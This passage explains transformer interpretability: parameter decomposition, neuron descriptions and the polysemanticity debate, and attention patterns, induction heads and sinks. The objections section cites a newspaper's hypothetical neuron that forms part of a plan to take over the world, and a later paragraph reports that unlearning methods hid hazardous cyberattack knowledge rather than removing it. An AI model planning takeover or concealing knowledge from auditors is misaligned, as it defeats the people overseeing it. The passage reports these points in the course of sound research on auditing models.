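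*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how parameter decomposition developed. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split the network into components, each as large as the network, and kept a fixed number active. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one components and learns to predict which ones are necessary for each input. A related method, L3D, looks for directions in the weights that reconstruct the gradients of individual examples.

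These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, uses a stricter test for unneeded pieces. Suppose two supposedly unneeded pieces add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the model does need them. Stochastic parameter decomposition tries random combinations of full and partial removals, whereas VPD searches for the combination that changes the output most and trains the pieces so that even this combination has little effect.

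Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are trained networks that imitate MLP blocks using sparse features. VPD gave a better balance between using few pieces and reproducing the model's output. Its pieces were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, and it was less prone to splitting one concept across several pieces. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand, and the model's predictions of emotions changed as they expected.

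The target model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear how well VPD works on a model as large as Llama. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. But VPD did find that pieces in attention layers typically span several heads, so the copying test and MAPS, which examine one head at a time, could miss what these pieces do. In one layer, for example, a piece of the query weights responds to certain verbs such as "is", and that piece and a piece of the key weights together detect "it" combined with such a verb.

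## Inspecting individual neurons

An MLP block already comes divided into neurons, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had to train their components before interpreting them. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a constant offset in some models. An analyst can therefore take one neuron, collect the text that activates it and try to describe its function in a phrase.

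For several years, most researchers thought a phrase describing a neuron would usually be wrong or incomplete, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that most neurons are much easier to describe than researchers had thought. Researchers disagree partly about measurements and partly about what counts as one thing.

### From a corpus to a description

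Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. To describe them, an analyst goes through five steps.

1. Run the model on a large and varied body of text and record the neurons' activations, which for a gated model means hooking the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. Ten million tokens would give 4.6 trillion numbers, so the program keeps only a running list of examples for each neuron.
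2. For each neuron, keep the passages with the strongest positive activations and those with the strongest negative ones. Keep a random sample from the rest of the range too, and note whether the gate was open.
3. Describe each end of the range separately. A person or a language model can do this, but needs to see the text after the token as well as before it, since some neurons fire because a particular word is likely to come next.
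4. Test the description on text that played no part in writing it. In a detection test, a judge who has only the description says which passages will make the neuron fire. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the activation at every token.
5. Examine what the neuron writes to the residual stream. Multiplying its output vector by the unembedding gives a list of the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and the J-lens gives a similar list that takes account of later layers.

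Steps 3 and 5 can give quite different answers, because one looks at the neuron's input and the other at its output.

### Why sign and gate matter

Let $g$ and $u$ be a neuron's rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w$ its column in $W_{\text{down}}$. For an input $x$, the neuron adds

$$a\,w, \qquad a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),$$

to the residual stream. Its output vector $w$ never changes, so all the neuron can do is add more or less of $w$, or subtract it. Four combinations of signs are possible.

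| $g\cdot x$ | $u\cdot x$ | Activation $a$ | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | Adds a lot of $w$ |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | Subtracts a lot of $w$ |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Subtracts a little of $w$ |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Adds a little of $w$ |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate reading is negative, the activation stays small unless $u\cdot x$ is very large. Strong activations of either sign therefore usually need a positive gate reading. A list of the largest positive activations would omit the case in the second row of the table, even though that case affects the model as much as the first.

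*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which raises the score of "John" both for a prompt about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. When the neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$, and an analyst has to read the tokens at the negative end of $w$ to find "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

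The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, because changing the signs of both $u$ and $w$ reverses every activation but leaves $a\,w$ unchanged. Changing the sign of $g$ alters the neuron, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ doubles the activation but also makes no difference to the model, so analysts should compare the strength of two neurons using $|a|\,\lVert w\rVert$ instead of the raw activations.

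### Memories, and an illusion

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues gave the input and output of a neuron separate roles. They wrote the plain MLP block as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_m \sigma(k_m\cdot x)\,v_m ,$$

leaving out the offsets. Each key $k_m$ detects a pattern in the input, and the corresponding value $v_m$ is what the block retrieves when the pattern occurs. They asked people to read the passages that most strongly activated a sample of keys. The readers found recognisable patterns, mostly of wording in lower layers and more often of topic in higher ones. In the higher layers, the values also tended to favour the words that came next in those passages. Many keys had more than one pattern, which later researchers would regard as a problem.

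The same year, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how such readings can mislead. They found that the sentences in one dataset that most strongly activated a BERT neuron shared a clear theme, but the top sentences in another dataset shared a different theme that was just as clear. Any one dataset covers only a small part of what people can write, so its top sentences may share a property that has little to do with what the neuron detects. Steps 1 and 4 therefore need text from more than one source, because held-out sentences from the same dataset would confirm the first theme without revealing the error.

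### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

Reading passages by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate this for GPT-2 XL, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read passages alongside a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a vague explanation would score poorly even if it sounded convincing.

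Most explanations did badly. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they captured over half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

A neuron may score low because it responds to unrelated things, because GPT-4 missed what the inputs that activate it have in common, or because GPT-4 wrote a good explanation but then failed to apply it token by token. The 1.7% figure doesn't separate these causes.

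### Superposition and the turn to learned features

The leading account at the time was superposition, which would force at least some neurons to take part in representing several features.

But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network stores two features, with strengths $p$ and $q$ that are never negative, in two neurons with activations $p+q$ and $p+2q$. Each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features, neither of which is aligned with a single neuron. There is no superposition, since two neurons are enough for two features and subtraction recovers each feature exactly.

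*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons dedicated to a single feature and for neurons that represent features in combination, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probing, which trains a linear probe to recognise a feature from only a few neurons. If one neuron works nearly as well as many, it may be dedicated to that feature. Across more than 100 features, early layers mostly used combinations of neurons, as superposition would predict, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to features of the wider context. Larger models tended to use fewer neurons per feature.

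Most of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, and wrote in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that the approach is based on two hypotheses, superposition and that concepts are directions in activation space. Researchers who accepted both hypotheses had little reason to study single neurons.

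Unlike autoencoder features, neurons require no extra training to obtain and introduce no reconstruction error. If they were also about as sparse and as easy to interpret, there would be much less reason to train autoencoders.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., ICML 2026) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. A circuit is the set of components that a model uses for a task, and a sparse circuit is easier to study because it has fewer components.

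The result of this comparison depends on whether one represents neurons by their activations or by the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are only residual-stream coordinates. Someone who used the output coordinates would probably find that a circuit needs a great many of them, and might wrongly conclude that neurons are a poor basis.

To find the relevant neurons, Arora and colleagues used gradient-based attribution. In its simplest form, this estimates a neuron's effect on a score $y$ as

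$$\text{effect}_m \approx (a_m - a_m^0)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_m},$$

where $a_m^0$ is a reference value, such as the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. For agreement between subject and verb, $y$ could be the score of "are" minus the score of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". One backward pass gives the derivative for every neuron, so the analyst doesn't have to remove neurons one at a time. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which can fail when the activation changes a lot.

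On a standard benchmark for this kind of agreement, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. A second task required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons corresponded to separate steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and steering them changed the output. The second task is more informative about whether neurons are interpretable, because the neurons that control agreement could each be hard to describe.

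### The cat and the car

Nick Cammarata helped make the case against neurons. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, a 2020 study of the image classifier InceptionV1, and began the GPT-4 project at OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, when he was at the startup Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

The best-known example from *Zoom In* was a neuron that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars shared nothing relevant and the neuron had simply acquired two features. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the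 Researcher* reports that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The V-shape explanation is persuasive because it predicts these extra cases, which "cats and cars" doesn't. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision to the essay adds that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

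*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence than either reinterpretation. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most mixing. Instead, they had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network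 had several. However, Cammarata judged the neurons himself, and results from an image classifier may not apply to language models.

For the mixtures that remain, he proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another case, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in a review of the essay and the reactions to it, a neuron in a large language model fired on "pr" and on apparently random strings from web addresses. The strings were text encoded in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, and the decoded text had words containing "pr".

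A gated neuron has two poles, one at each end of its range. From what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand some 2% to 4%.

Even if these figures are right, there is still superposition in the residual stream. Llama's 458,752 neurons all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If most neurons stand for concepts of their own, then the stream holds many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is what the superposition hypothesis claims. The overlap may be harmless, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, and few neurons fire strongly at once. Cammarata argues only that unrelated concepts don't share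 a neuron, which doesn't rule out overlap between the neurons' output vectors.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% don't form a series

Press accounts set the 90% against the 1.7% from 2023, and Hindustan Times adds a third figure of about 70%. They measure different things.

| Figure | Model | Units | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | About 307,000 neurons | GPT-4's short explanation predicts over half the variance |
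| 70% | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning, as judged by Cammarata with current AI tools |
| 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two figures come from the same model, so the difference between them comes from the tools and the criterion rather than the neurons. The figures don't show how much each contributed. The sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, far too small to affect the comparison.

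A neuron with one perfectly clear meaning can fail the 2023 test. Suppose it fires on exactly 1% of tokens, always when the text is about the Titanic, and the strength of its firing has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The explanation "the Titanic" says when the neuron fires but not how strongly. The best prediction from it is 5 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, which captures

$$\frac{0.01\times0.99\times5^2}{0.01\times(5^2+5^2)-(0.01\times5)^2} \approx 49.7\%$$

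of the variance, just under the threshold. With random background activity of standard deviation 0.5 on every token, the share drops to about 33%. By the criterion of one main meaning, this neuron passes easily in both cases.

The 70% and 90% figures are for different models and different units. If 90% of poles (the ends of a neuron) have a single function, and the two ends are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single function at each end. Those two functions may be unrelated, and an audit of poles could still count the neuron as two successes.

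In a note on his figure, Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job also depends on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and the neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting such passages lowers the share. For strong activations, in small samples he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%. His tools could also miss what a neuron's activations had in common. One listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

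Another low figure from 2023 has a similar problem. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but those neurons came from a single-layer model. Mowshowitz calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways, and also says the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

### Goodfire's tests

A month later, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata is one of the five researchers, and the figures that follow are Goodfire's own.

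Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of the influence comes from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If this holds generally, an analyst can describe most of what a neuron does by describing only the two ends of its range.

The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. Average loss can also change very little even when the loss on rare tokens changes a lot. If the average loss is 2 and losing a skill raises the loss by 4 on 1% of tokens, the average goes up by only 0.04, or 2%. The study contains a step that restores reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably the small positive ones that arise when both readings of a gated neuron are negative. So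 some weak activations seem to matter more than the loss figure suggests.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and effects instead of by the topic of the text. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and treated each distinct pattern of these connections as a mode. Two passages that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron's activation has the same causes and effects in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

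AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the study tested them in three ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model with only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activations token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair at all.
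- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection fairly easy. Most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so a description as broad as "ships" might score well for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. A stricter test would use passages on neighbouring topics that don't activate the neuron. Accuracy of 95% also means less for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose 1,000 passages in a million activate the neuron, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. It correctly picks 950 of the 1,000 but also wrongly picks 49,950 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its picks are right.

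Simulation is harder to pass with a vague description, because the judge has to estimate roughly how strongly the neuron activates, and the score depends on the effect on the model's predictions. However, the 73% is a share of what the best possible repair would recover. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair recovered 0.008, a score of 73% would mean a recovery of about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase in loss.

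The synthesis result rules out the simplest version of the BERT illusion, in which a description fits only one corpus, because the new text was not in that corpus. But the result concerns the extreme end of the range, where the researchers find neurons easiest to describe.

### What a neuron writes

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap approached the problem by looking at neurons' outputs. The "John" neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, since it responds to text about password crackers and the Gospels, which have little in common, but its output is simple because it raises the score of the name "John" in both cases.

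Researchers used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated subjects but always promotes the same word wouldn't count towards this figure, which is not equivalent to the 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't understand. The J-lens could also miss a component of the output vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

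Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Belrose and colleagues had found large differences between layers, but mainly in whole residual-stream vectors, and the differences were largest in certain older model families. Both findings can be true if neurons' outputs keep their meaning while the mix of everything else in the stream changes with depth.

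Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested. A model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many of these neurons. The neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst can still work out how the model recalls it, but only by examining several neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the second half of the study, tests neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly, their descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original,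 and found neurons behind behaviour that the fine-tuning had introduced. These neurons helped an auditor discover the behaviour. In models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

These results hold whether or not 90% of neurons have a single function. Someone who needs a detector for harmful text only has to find a few neurons that detect it, and can check them directly.

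### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains how it came to respond to both "iy" and a phrase without those letters. But a reader who wants to know what its activation means on a given page still has to consider two possibilities, just as if the neuron had acquired the two features at random. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on what one counts as one thing, and says that why things share a neuron matters much more. This is a fair answer for understanding how networks learn, but it helps less with monitoring a model,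 where the number of possible meanings matters whatever their origin.

Goodfire's November study comes closer to meeting the objection because it defines a mode by causes and effects, which doesn't rely on whether two topics seem related. Someone still has to decide how different two arrangements must be to count as two modes.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have understood all of it, Hindustan Times reports. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An accurate description of either neuron alone would miss this. Cammarata responds to the general problem by arguing that explanations constrain one another, so mapping the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts of interest. He suggests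 that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

Other recent work also goes against the optimistic view. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. They argue that a description written in a single pass can't capture such neurons adequately, so they use several cooperating AI agents. Goodfire's agents and modes suggest that it would agree about single-pass descriptions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image network AlexNet more completely and more interpretably than neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and isn't a transformer, so Cammarata could reply that its neurons were messy for reasons that later architectures removed.

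A control could narrow the disagreement about looseness. An analyst could take the strongest passages for two randomly chosen neurons, shuffle them together and give them to the same describers as if they came from one neuron. If the describers often find one main job for these mixtures, then finding one for 90% of real poles is weak evidence that those poles have one. If they rarely do, the V shape and the "pr" words are more likely to be what the neurons detect than connections a determined reader could find between any two things.

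## Inspecting attention patterns

Attention patterns take less guesswork to interpret than neurons. Each row of a pattern shows which positions a head copies from, while an analyst studying a neuron has to collect examples that activate it and guess what they have in common. But a large entry in the pattern doesn't mean that the token affected the model's output. In many language models, much of the attention goes to a token that contributes almost nothing.

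### From a table to a few scores

Suppose one head of a decoder produces this pattern, with a row for each token that receives information:

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| **sat** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| **down** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the row for "sat", the head copies mostly from "cat". The upper right is empty because tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so the single entry in its row is always 1 and doesn't help explain the head. In a plot of a longer text, a vertical stripe means every position attends to the same token, and a diagonal line means each position attends to the token a fixed distance back.

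Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so analysts usually reduce each table to a few scores before looking at any of them. Four are common:

- **Entropy**, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$ averaged over the rows, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. The row for "sat" has an entropy of 0.64. Since $e^{0.64}\approx1.9$, it is about as spread out as an even split between two tokens.
- **Previous-token share** is the average of $A_{i,i-1}$. It is best to start from the third row, because in the second row the previous token is also the first one. Here the share is 0.45.
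- **First-token share** is the average of $A_{i,1}$ from the second row on, here 0.57.
- **Prefix-matching score** measures, on repeated random tokens, how much attention goes to the token that came next last time. It identifies induction heads.

Measures of attention need a baseline. In a decoder, position $i$ can attend only to the first $i$ tokens, so even attention gives the first token a share of $1/i$. That averages 2.9% over positions 2 to 160, so a first-token share of 0.5 on a 160-token prompt is about 17 times the even share. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) puts the even share close to $1/T$ for $T$ tokens, which does not account for this limit and would make 0.5 about 80 times the even share. Prompt length matters in trained models too. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found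 that its measure of attention to the first token tended to fall as texts got longer, so analysts should compare heads on prompts of equal length.

### Induction heads

Given "A B … A", an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Take the tokens "lamp green seven lamp". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "green" attends to "lamp" and adds a record of that token to the residual stream at "green".
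2. In a later layer, the query at the second "lamp" matches the key at "green", because that key now contains the record of "lamp". The induction head therefore attends to "green".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "green" into the residual stream at the second "lamp", which raises its score as the next token.

A single layer isn't enough, because a head computes its score from the vectors at two positions, and the plain embedding of "green" holds no information about the token before it.

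*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying). Using random tokens rules out the possibility that a head attends to a token just because it is a plausible next word, as "green" might be after "lamp" in ordinary text.

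*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measures prefix matching on 50 random tokens, repeated four times, and averages over five such sequences. The 50 tokens exclude the 4% most common and least common in the vocabulary. With $P=50$ and $I$ for the positions after the first copy, the score can be written as

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\ \sum_{k\ge1} A_{i,\;i-kP+1},$$

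where the inner sum runs over the earlier copies. A head that spread its attention evenly would score under 0.02. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The test doesn't need language at all. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran it on random speech tokens, random text tokens and a mixture, and found similar distributions of heads in all three cases.

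*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* uses only the prefix-matching score and assumes that a high score specifically indicates an induction head. This assumption is usually safe, but in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well and then lowered the score of the token they attended to. A second measurement can distinguish these from induction heads, such as the copying score added in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which is based on eigenvalues, like the test Elhage and colleagues used. The prompt should also begin with the model's usual start token. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left it out of one test, so some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored far too low.

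Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Ablating these heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational, so something else could have caused both changes.

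Their paper includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tests the patterns more directly. In two-layer models without MLP blocks, he replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting damage with that from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. The simple account of an induction head is therefore mostly right, but it leaves out about a quarter of what the head's attention pattern contributed to the model's predictions.

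### Early results from BERT

Researchers interpreted attention patterns before anyone had named induction heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token, which BERT can see because it is an encoder. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no token received more than about 10%.

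They also tested whether heads' attention matched grammatical relations between words. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, and compared the accuracy of these predictions with that of always choosing the word at the best fixed distance.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to its determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb to its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
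| Verb to its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Nouns in a compound | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Always picking the next word matches the 70% accuracy on compounds, but the heads for determiners and direct objects must depend on more than distance. No single head did well on grammar as a whole.

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates and ends passages. It occurs twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens, so uniform attention would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply. In the head for direct objects, for example, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. From layer 5 on, the gradients also indicated that changing the attention to [SEP] would hardly change BERT's output. Another possible explanation was that [SEP] collects a summary of the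 passage for other heads to read, but the [SEP] positions put over 90% of their attention on [SEP] tokens, so they gathered little from the passage.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

Researchers now call a token like [SEP] an attention sink. In language models that read from left to right, the usual sink is the first token, often a special start token with no meaning of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. The survey counts a heavily attended token as a sink only if it is uninformative, since a head may attend to a word because the word is important. Other sinks include punctuation and, in vision transformers, patches of plain background.

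A widely discussed explanation for attention to the first token is that the softmax makes each row sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must still go somewhere harmless. The first token is a suitable place because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so no other token changes its vector, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes. If every text begins with the same start token, that vector is always the same.

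*When Attention Sink Emerges* found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it a high attention score. Its value vector is short too, so attending to this sink adds little to the residual stream. The first token often has the massive activations that can dominate PCA, but normalisation removes their size before the head computes keys and values.

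How an attention sink forms depends on the model's architecture. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three parts: a learned offset in the queries, the first MLP block's transformation of the position vector, and structure in the key weights. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. A model with rotary encoding adds no position vector to the residual stream, so its sink must form another way.

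Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different positions, and too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink can switch a head off. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector. A head that gives the first token a large share of its attention on average can therefore still have a clear function, but to find it the analyst has to look at the few rows where the attention goes elsewhere.

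This theory predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the start token more than 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Small models that they trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many. Both results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler view that larger models have more specialised heads, which are idle more often.

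A third experiment is weaker evidence. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma 7B's input and found that the change spread further through the model when they left out the start token. But removing that token may damage the model in other ways, and a damaged model's patterns can't show what the sink does in a working one. In one of their own small models, which always had a start token during training, leaving it out reduced the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. An analyst who forgets the start token may also record patterns the model never produces in normal use.

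Some researchers doubt that sinks do nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. In a decoder, the first token can add a constant vector but can't hold information about the tokens after it, so any sink that summarises a particular image or text must come later in the sequence.

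### Gates and learned sinks

If heads use sinks because they can't attend to nothing, giving them another way to write nothing should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with a gate on each head's output $y_i$, before the matrix $W_O$:

$$y_i' = y_i\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i).$$

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token's normalised stream vector $x_i$, so the head can shut off its output at that position. The experiments compared several kinds of gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens.

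| Gate | Share of attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output, one value per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 |
| On each head's output, one value per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On head outputs, same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| On each head's output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
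| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

Gating works best when each head has its own gate, when the gate depends on the token doing the attending, and when it can close almost completely. All three results fit the explanation that heads need a way to do nothing. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a large attention sink, so sinks don't require massive activations.

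The effect may depend on scale. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about one million parameters and could not reproduce it, although changing only the training objective removed nearly all of the sink.

DeepSeek-V4 takes a different approach. The term it adds to the softmax is $e^b$, where $b$ is a learned number:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive a lot of attention, so a measure of how idle a head is should sum the attention shares of the first token and the extra term.

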